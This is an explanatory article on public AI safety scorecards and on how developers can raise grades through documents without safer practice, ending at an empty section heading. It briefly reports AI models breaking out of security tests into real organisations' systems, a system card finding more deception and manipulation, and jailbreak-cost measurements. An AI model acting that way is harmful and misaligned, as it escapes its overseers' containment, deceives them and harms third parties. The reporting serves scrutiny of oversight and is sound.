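# Public safety scorecards of AI developers and how ratings are gamed

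## What safety scorecards measure and what gaming them means

An AI safety scorecard is a public rating that compares AI companies on a fixed list of criteria and gives each company a grade, score or rank. Non-profits and university groups publish most scorecards. The scorecards mainly rate frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others). Each criterion, or indicator, covers one thing a company might do or publish, and the organisation that produces the scorecard (the rater) scores it using a stated type of evidence. Most of that evidence comes from the companies' own publications, so a company can raise its grade by writing more, or writing differently, without becoming safer.

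The oldest of the main scorecards dates from October 2023 and the newest from December 2026.

- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford research centre, scores how much developers disclose about their models. Its average went from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and back down to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card that this non-profit began in November 2024. Seven outside experts gave nine companies letter grades, and the best overall mark was Anthropic's C+.
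- SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies the same kind of reading to twelve companies, with 65 criteria and a percentage score.
- AI Lab Watch, by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives percentage scores for a wider set of safety work. He last updated it in September 2025.
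- *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on promises they signed up to between July 2023 and July 2024.
- FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards.
- Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

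### Who uses the grades

Developers have a reason to game AI safety grades only if they gain something from better ones, and journalists are the only outside group that demonstrably uses the grades. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of its December 2025 scorecard in *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, Reuters and *Nature*, among others. When the next edition came out in July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades and the changes in rank. The agency story behind NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* includes a reply from Mistral, the French developer in last place, which said the framework did not suit its way of developing models.

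Developers also pay some attention, though the main evidence for this comes from the rater itself. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, thought the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, with four of the five American companies, all but Meta, now answering its survey. For the next edition, Meta answered and xAI, which had answered before, did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers feed several others, so some of that movement may reflect who answered rather than changes in safety practices. But Meta had also published a fuller safety framework in the meantime, and the two effects cannot be separated using the grades alone.

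Beyond that, there is little evidence. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025), many institutional investors ask companies to align with the OECD's AI Principles or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. No known shareholder proposal cites a safety scorecard. Artificial Analysis intends its index to help buyers choose models, but there is no evidence here that any buyer has used it that way. In a letter that the Office of Senator Britt publicised, four US senators compared system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model, describing its tests and safeguards) to nutrition labels and pressed for better public reporting. No lawmaker is known to have cited a scorecard grade. It is unknown whether engineers choose or leave an employer because of its grade.

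The documented reward for a good rating is reputational. InfoCom's *Ανεπαρκή τα μέτρα ασφαλείας των κολοσσών της ΤΝ έναντι των παγκόσμιων προτύπων* (2025), a Greek press article, describes the purpose of the AI Safety Index as reputational pressure to offset strong profit motives. Even a small reward can distort behaviour when it takes little effort to earn, and adding a few paragraphs to a policy document takes much less effort than a month of extra testing before a launch. Companies also write these documents for regulators. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so a better document does not prove that a company was trying to improve its grade.

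### The four kinds of evidence

An indicator can count a disclosure, a commitment, a practice or an outcome.

Disclosure is information that a company chooses to make public. For example, the AI Safety Index has an indicator for whether companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user's message. A commitment is a written promise about what the company will do, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. The index also counts whether a company has signed these.

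A practice is something a company does, such as outside testing before release, whether or not it tells anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, and that at least one evaluator could use a model with its safety filters off. An outcome is a result of the practice: incidents, harms, or measured resistance to misuse. FAR.AI measured resistance by the dollar cost of getting past a model's safeguards. Its testers put that cost at $24 for Grok 4.5 in the model's weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak (a single technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) below an estimated $14,000.

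An indicator meant to measure a company's safety practices can partly measure what the company discloses. In its risk assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute looks for assessments that companies have implemented, not for stated commitments. But one of the six indicators there scores how openly a company describes its elicitation, the work testers do to draw out everything a model can do. Some of the information about outside testing also comes from a survey that the companies fill in themselves.

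Practices and outcomes reflect safety more directly, but raters mostly cannot see them. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so a reviewer struggles to tell a company that hides good work from one that does poor work. The institute leaves spending on protecting model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model) out of its index because companies rarely publish that figure. It cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

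Outcomes are also hard to score, partly because scorecards give much of their attention to catastrophes that have not happened and so cannot be counted. For smaller harms, the total depends on how incidents are collected. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission and English-language media supply a disproportionate share. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically, reached a six-month average of 326 incidents per month. A company with more users will presumably appear more often in either database, however careful it is. Tests of models avoid that problem but cover a narrow range of harms, and the Future of Life Institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor. Raters fall back on disclosures and commitments because documents are public, easy to collect and can be scored with the same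 checklist for every company.

The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% for their written policies. AI Lab Watch, which also counts other safety work, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

It is also unclear what a high score based on documents reflects. In the White House study, the six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that the Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Its members probably score higher both because they do more for safety and because they have better guidance on how to show it.

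Commitments are also a weak measure because companies can take them back. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near agreed danger lines. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", even though several of its own indicators count them.

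### Gaming, misreporting and decoupling

Gaming a scorecard means raising a score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. If both rise together, the company has improved, whatever its motive. Gaming doesn't require false statements, but gaming that uses false or misleading data is called misreporting. For example, a developer might tell the rater that outside testers had three weeks with a model when they had three days.

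Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate and then shield their daily work from them. Decoupling can happen without a scorecard, as when a company adopts a policy to satisfy a regulator or managers let a sincere policy lapse. The institute described something close to decoupling at Meta, where it found the whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality but said the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

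Whether raising a score counts as gaming depends largely on which quality the score is meant to track. Publishing more useful information is by definition an improvement on a transparency index, but it may also raise a safety grade without improving safety.

Suppose a company has followed a good safety policy for years and now publishes it. Its safety grade rises, but this does not seem to be gaming, because the old grade was too low and the new one is more accurate. A literal reading of the definition would count it as gaming, since the grade rose without any change in the company's practice. It is better to read the definition as covering only cases where a company pushes its score above what its quality warrants. Readers can still be misled if they take the higher grade to mean that the company became safer this year.

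If a company raises its score by writing a new policy but then ignores the policy, the score overstates the quality of its safety practices. This is gaming, and if the gap between score and quality lasts, it is also decoupling. It is misreporting as well if the company gives the rater false information about its current practices, such as a survey answer claiming that staff already follow the policy. A policy that only promises future action is not misreporting, even if the company doesn't intend to keep the promise.

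A company that writes a policy purely for the grade and starts to follow it a year later is harder to classify. During that year it is gaming the scorecard, because its score overstates its practice. Once it follows the policy, the scorecard has achieved what its designers hoped for. On the day of grading, a rater who sees only documents cannot tell this company from one that will never follow its policy, since both have published the same text. Tegmark's own example of progress, Google's greater transparency about its whistleblower policy, doesn't show whether Google already follows the policy, will follow it later or never will. To find out, someone would have to check how Google treats the people who use it.

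### Why rewards spoil a measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value once people gain from scoring well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, observing that a statistical regularity tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. The same could happen to safety frameworks. When few companies wrote one, a long and careful framework was probably a fair sign that the company took the risks seriously. Once a rater awards points for frameworks, careless companies have a reason to write them too, so a framework becomes weaker evidence that a company is careful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* estimates how much safety the industry could gain from better frameworks, explicitly assuming that framework quality correlates with risk reduction. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt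 that such a correlation would hold once frameworks are scored.

Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because someone measures it. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea in fieldwork on law school rankings. It is broader than gaming because it also includes honest improvement, so proof that developers react to a scorecard does not show whether they are getting safer.

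Neither idea tells a rater how much effort will move, or when. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied a model for that in 1991. An employer wants an agent to work on two tasks but can measure only the first. Their motivating example was teachers: a bonus for test scores may draw time away from curiosity and creative thinking, which no test captures. The agent bears a private cost of effort and works on each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. The employer chooses the bonus per unit of measured performance, α, and the best choice is

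α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes more work on the other harder. r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The numerator matters most here. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort, and their value has to be subtracted. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero, or even a penalty. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, so the subtraction becomes an addition and a bonus on the measured task raises effort on both.

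For a scorecard, documentation is the measured task and practice is the unmeasured one. The comparison with an employer is loose, because a rater pays no wages and the press and public decide what a grade is worth. Developers also have reasons to work on safety that don't depend on grades, including lawsuits, regulation and the beliefs of their own staff.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between practice and documentation. Each unit of practice adds 1 point to its score and each unit of documentation adds 3, but only practice lowers risk. With *p* units of practice, the score is *p* + 3(10 − *p*), or 30 − 2*p*. Each unit moved from documentation to practice lowers the score by 2 points, so a developer that cares only about its score will put all its effort into documentation.

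| Division of effort | Practice | Documentation | Score | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All practice | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| All documentation | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The ranking comes out upside down, with the safest developer at the bottom. The three-to-one price is invented, but writing can certainly be a cheap way to gain points. The Future of Life Institute introduces its advice to companies as ways to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort", and the advice includes publishing a full safety framework and publicising a whistleblower policy. (It also includes building a substantial safety team, which is not modest at all.)

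If documentation must also be honest, and each unit of it requires one unit of practice to describe, the developer's best option is 5 units of each, which earns 20 points and lowers risk by 5. A developer that cares only about its grade now does real safety work, because it needs that work to produce the documentation.

The amount of practice the condition secures depends on how much documentation one unit of practice can support. If it supports *k* units, the developer puts 10/(1 + *k*) units into practice. If *k* is 4, for example because one round of tests can fill a system card, a blog post, a survey answer and a policy annex, practice falls to 2 units and the score rises to 26.

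The example understates the value of documentation, because published test results let outsiders find mistakes, and any such benefit would make the loss smaller. As the example stands, the honest developer at 5 and 5 gets twice the score of one that puts all its effort into practice, but achieves only half the fall in risk, and it has written nothing false. The scoring rule also does not enforce honesty. If the rater has to take official reports as truthful, a developer that invents all 10 units of documentation still gets 30 points.

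## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has published the AI Safety Index four times, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The July 2026 edition, which the institute calls Summer 2026, was still the latest in early December 2026, according to the institute's home page. The institute publishes its method and the evidence its reviewers read, so outsiders can estimate how far a company could raise its grade with documents alone.

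### How the institute makes a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff started from a public ranking of model capabilities as of 11 April and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and, for the first time, Mistral from France.

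They then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They had used 35 of these in December 2025 and added one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Most of the evidence was public and came from system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. The rest came from a survey that the institute emailed to the companies on 20 April. It had 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets by company and indicator.

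Seven outside experts graded the companies. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in governance, and each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. A reviewer read the sheets for a domain and gave each company one letter grade for the whole domain. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

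The rest is averaging. Each letter has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the mean of its reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the mean of the six domain scores:

overall score = (risk assessment + current harms + safety frameworks + existential safety + governance + information sharing) / 6

The domains all have the same weight, although Information Sharing has ten indicators and Safety Frameworks has four.

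The institute appears to round scores down when it turns them back into letters, which can make a tiny change look like a real one. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and got a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C. That difference of 0.03 is smaller than the effect of a single step, say from C+ to C, in one of the six domains. (One passage of the full report still calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+.)

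### What the indicators count

The table below sorts the indicators by the main kind of evidence each definition requires. This takes some judgement, because several definitions mix two kinds.

| Domain | Disclosure | Commitment | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
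| Governance & Accountability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 14 | 5 |

Eighteen of the 37 indicators cover disclosures or commitments. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, those 18 would account for about 51% of the overall score, practices for about 40% and outcomes for about 9%. Two of the commitment indicators, on a company's legal structure and its reporting of serious incidents, could also be classed as practices, which would lower the 51% to about 45%.

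The four indicators in Safety Frameworks, which the institute borrows from SaferAI, all assess a published policy. The indicators that measure outcomes are four sets of benchmark results and the new one on major incidents, all in Current Harms.

Even the indicators of practice depend heavily on what companies write. The evidence on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, comes from the companies' own system cards. The sheet lists the tests each card describes, often with page numbers, and includes the company's verdict. For Claude Opus 4.7, reviewers read Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misalignment was "very low", though higher than for its models before Claude Mythos Preview. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are "Not Mentioned", and would be the same whether the companies ran no such tests or kept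 them private.

The elicitation indicator is listed under Risk Assessment but scores disclosure. The sheet lists four elicitation methods for Meta and one for xAI. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned one method and referred readers to a report on the previous model for details, so the institute's staff added the methods described in that older report. Google DeepMind may well have used the same methods again, but its entry would have been shorter without that reference, even if its testing had been identical.

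By contrast, a company cannot honestly earn credit for human uplift trials without running a controlled experiment that compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model they were grading. Anthropic had run two on its previous model, Opus 4.6.

Some indicators in Information Sharing take little effort to satisfy, because they require only a signature or a form. They include signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, answering the institute's survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. Endorsing the statement requires no further action. Signing the code may be stronger evidence than the other two, because the code sets out what signatories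 should do, including how they should test their models.

### How far documents can move a score

xAI scored 0.65 overall in July 2026, which is an F, and got a D in Information Sharing. Suppose it published enough to earn a B in that domain and changed nothing else. Its domain score would rise from 1.0 to 3.0, and a domain makes up one sixth of the total:

0.65 + (3.0 − 1.0) / 6 = 0.98

xAI would get a D- and move from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.87 and Z.ai at 0.88, with no change in any model. The result doesn't depend on the rounding. A D can stand for any domain score from 1.0 up to 1.3, and even from the top of that range a B would take xAI to 0.93.

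A B would be hard to get, though, since only Anthropic scored that high in Information Sharing, with a B+. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a C in December 2025, which is a more realistic target. Regaining it would raise xAI's overall score by 0.17 to 0.82. xAI would stay in seventh place but would no longer have an F. Axios focused on the F grades, naming xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the companies that failed.

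A single signature adds much less to a company's score. If reviewers weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, so going from no credit to full credit (an A) on one of them would add about 0.07. A company that signed the EU code, answered the survey and endorsed the superintelligence statement, all for the first time, would gain about 0.20. That is small compared with the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI, but it could matter in the middle of the table, where only 0.07 separated fourth place from sixth in December 2025.

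### Whether reviewers discount empty paper

Reviewers don't have to reward everything a company publishes, although these calculations assume that they will. Because there are no fixed weights, a reviewer can give a signature no credit, and a company can't work out in advance how much credit a document will get.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers give limited credit for documents alone. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, but they got a little credit in that domain for signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference", and DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F. In Information Sharing, Google DeepMind got a B- although it had published neither its system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave, while xAI had published some system prompts and got a D. Reviewers who simply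 counted documents would have given these two companies much closer grades.

The panel also compared policies with conduct and found that whistleblowing records did not match policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. The evidence included retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind and an allegation that OpenAI had fired someone for speaking up. OpenAI's governance grade fell from C+ to C between the two latest editions.

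Criticism in the reviewers' comments did not always lower a company's grade. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Meta had also backed away from its pause commitments, and its grade in the same domain rose from D+ to C-. Google DeepMind's grade in that domain fell from C+ to C, but its grade for Information Sharing rose from C to B-, even though reviewers criticised the gap between its chief executive's public messages and Google's political conduct.

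Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and risk tiers, so the added detail may have outweighed the weaker promise. If so, a company can drop its most demanding commitment and still improve its grade by documenting the remaining ones better. Alternatively, the critical reviewer may have marked Anthropic down while the rest of the panel didn't. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the individual grades are confidential.

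### A rater with causes of its own

The institute also campaigns on policy in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) commented on the US Senate midterm results as the institute's head of US policy, under the heading "The pro-human movement is winning".

Three indicators leave the index open to the objection that it partly measures agreement with its publisher. Under one, a company earns credit for endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute itself organised. Under another, it earns credit for answering the institute's survey. The third covers a company's role in shaping AI safety laws, and reviewers criticised OpenAI under it for opposing SB 53, a California safety bill, and for its connection to a political funding group.

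Some of the three indicators are weaker than others. Lobbying is something a company does, and a company that fights a duty to report incidents has given some evidence of how it would behave without that duty, though it may also just think the bill is badly written. Answering a survey gives reviewers information they would not otherwise have. The endorsement is the hardest to defend, because a developer could run excellent tests and still believe a ban is a mistake.

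The effect on the ranking is probably small. By the estimate above, the endorsement is worth at most about 0.07, and it can't change anyone's rank if no company endorses the statement. The damage to trust may be larger, since a company that dislikes its grade can point to that indicator and ignore the other 36. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but the panel includes Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. Readers can't check how much weight any reviewer gave to policy positions.

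A different accusation is that safety organisations are too kind to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose benchmarks the index uses, led a public statement in November 2026 that accused Anthropic of weakening its commitments while cultivating an image of responsibility. The center's *AISN #86* says such criticism is rare partly because Anthropic's leaders fund much of the field. That accusation doesn't fit the index's reviewers well. They put Anthropic first, but they also criticised its retreat on pausing and its military work, and called its plan for controlling future systems "entirely inadequate".

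### The companies that did not answer

Five companies answered the survey for Summer 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that answered all ranked above the four that didn't.

This pattern has at least two explanations. Answering should itself raise a score, but companies that do more safety work also have more to report, and so have more reason to answer. Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that answered, scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud, the highest-scoring company that didn't, scored 0.87. This suggests that answering alone does not raise a score much, though one pair of companies is too little evidence to be sure.

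The institute has its own interest in a high response rate. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the participation of five companies in the December 2025 survey "a win for transparency". The number was still five in July 2026, after Meta joined and xAI dropped out. The current method leaves each reviewer to decide how to treat a blank entry, including whether to lower the grade for it, and reviewers disagreed in the governance domain. Some saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

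Tegmark said in a news agency story carried by NDTV that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral replied that the framework does not suit how it develops models, and this objection has some merit. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by further training, and a company has much less control over that once users have the model itself.

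But this explains only a small part of Mistral's result, an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. The three Chinese companies also release open models, and two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a C- in Current Harms. Mistral got an F in that domain, partly because of poor benchmark results. An open developer can also publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy as easily as a closed one.

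Chinese companies could make a similar complaint. The institute acknowledges that they may publish fewer voluntary commitments because their regulators rely on binding rules and technical standards. It gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law for each domain and lets them decide how much allowance to make.

### Meta, xAI and the whistleblowing policies

Comparing editions is difficult because the companies, indicators and reviewers all change. The first edition graded only six companies. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article that reported a C for Anthropic and D+ or lower for the other five, including an F for Meta. The article quoted Tegmark as saying the purpose was "not to shame anybody". The two latest editions are the most comparable because they share 35 indicators and most of their reviewers.

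| Domain | Meta, Dec 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, Dec 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Z.ai, Dec 2025 | Z.ai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | D | D- | D+ | F |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | F | F | D | C- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D | D- | D- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | D+ | D | F | D | F |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | C | D | C- | D |
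| Overall score | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10. The two companies that had been directly above it, xAI and Z.ai, had both fallen below 0.9. Only the 0.22 increase in Meta's own score can be evidence of progress.

That gain came from four domains: Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing. In Current Harms, the only domain with outcome indicators, Meta's grade fell from D+ to D-. The two new indicators may account for some of that fall, since reviewers cited incidents with sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

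Meta certainly changed its documents. It published a fuller framework and a long safety report on its model Muse Spark, as state laws such as California's SB 53 were starting to require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. It probably changed its practice too, at least in testing, though the grades give no evidence of better outcomes. The Muse Spark report describes tests on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, some on a version of the model without its usual refusals, and reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external evaluations than before. But if Meta had been running such tests for years without publishing them, only the documents changed.

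xAI's fall is also a mixture. Its largest drops were in Governance, from D to F, and in Information Sharing, from C to D. Both domains use survey answers, and xAI had stopped giving any, so the obvious explanation is missing paperwork. Z.ai is a useful check on this, because it did answer the survey in 2026. Its governance grade fell from D to F as well, and its grade for Information Sharing fell from C- to D. xAI might therefore have lost much of its score even if it had answered. The panel had a new member and may have become stricter with companies that show little evidence.

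xAI's own system card for Grok 4.1 reported increases in both deception and manipulation, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. Reviewers also cited reports that Grok had generated sexual abuse imagery of children on a large scale. These reports could hardly have affected the change in xAI's score, because it already had an F in Current Harms in December 2025.

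The whistleblowing policies are easier to judge. OpenAI was the only company with a published policy when Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article, described the Summer 2025 edition. By July 2026 Anthropic had published a policy too, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

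The policies are strongest on how employees can report a concern and weakest on what happens after they do. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigations and quality control. Together with the poor records at several companies, these scores are evidence that companies changed their documents, but not that they changed how they treat employees. Publishing a policy did not obviously raise grades either. Anthropic's governance grade was A- in Summer 2025, before it published its policy, then B- in December 2025 and B in July 2026.

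### The break-ins of July 2026

In its July 2026 index, the institute ranked Anthropic first overall and named OpenAI the leader in Risk Assessment. Within weeks, these two highest-ranked companies both disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests.

The grades could not have reflected these disclosures, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. But Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's break-ins went back to April and that one of the models involved was Claude Opus 4.7, the model the index's reviewers had assessed. The reviewers were working from Anthropic's documents, which did not yet mention the break-ins.

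It would be easy to conclude that the index had ranked the companies upside down. There are three reasons not to.

- A model has to be capable before it can break into anything. The highest-ranked companies also build some of the most capable models, while DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies.
- The break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. A company that runs no such tests gives its models no occasion to escape from one, and it also gets a worse grade in Risk Assessment.
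- The public can compare companies only on incidents that it hears about. A company that publishes little may have had similar incidents, or may not have looked for them.

A fair comparison would need the number of test runs at each company, the conditions of those runs and every incident that followed, including those at companies with an F. None of these data are public. With two companies and no usable comparison group, it is impossible to tell from the break-ins whether companies with higher grades have more or fewer incidents.

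They do show that a company can lead Risk Assessment and still fail to contain its own tests. None of the six indicators in that domain assesses how well a company isolates the models it is testing. The closest indicator is in the Existential Safety domain and covers how companies monitor and control models during internal use. Both companies got a D+ in Existential Safety.

The reviewers' comments were more accurate than the grade for Risk Assessment. They warned that companies were neglecting the risks of using models internally, and noted that OpenAI had finished its outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. A reader who saw only the letter grades would have missed this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

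The structure of the index also limits how much any outcome can affect a company's overall score. If the panel had known about the break-ins and had given both companies an F in Current Harms, Anthropic would have lost a B-, worth at least 2.7 points in that domain, and its overall score would have fallen by about 0.45, from 2.66 to 2.21. OpenAI would have lost a C, worth at least 2.0, and its overall score would have fallen by about 0.33, from 2.28 to 1.95. Anthropic would still have come first, and Google DeepMind would have moved up to second with 2.01. Reviewers could also have lowered the grades for Risk Assessment or Existential Safety, but the method does not require this.

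## SaferAI's ratings of written safety policies

SaferAI is a French non-profit whose indicators the AI Safety Index uses to assess safety frameworks. It also publishes its own ratings, which examine the text of the frameworks in much more detail. These ratings assess only what a company has written in its framework, clause by clause, so a company could raise its score by editing that document alone.

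### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (revised March 2026), scored twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 summit in Seoul. They drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, arguing that the public may expect similar assurances from AI companies. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score.

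- Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong, including risks that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, and which test results would require which safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, such as security against theft of the model, and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can object to them and who audits them.

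Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% means it gives sparse details, and 75% means it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. The assessors score "we may consider" below "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to a statement that lets it choose whether to act. They then average the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

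One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the marks. They published over 100,000 words of explanation, including the passages and reasoning behind each mark and advice on how to improve. This lets anyone dispute a mark, but it also gives each company a detailed list of passages to rewrite.

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered everything a company published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the ratings to safety frameworks because some companies publish far more than others, and because a system card may describe something a company did only once. Companies can therefore no longer gain points by publishing more papers, but the ratings also exclude the evidence that came closest to showing what companies do in practice.

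The scale is easy to misread as a measure of implementation, although the assessors saw only documents. Its description of a 90% mark includes the words "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on the previous edition, said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
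|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
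| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

The scores are low partly because the ratings compare companies with what mature industries do after decades of practice. Some also reflect different aims. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere leaves out several catastrophic risks because it considers the research on them immature. It came last overall but got the highest mark of the twelve companies for explaining how it decides which risks to tackle first.

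### What one sentence is worth

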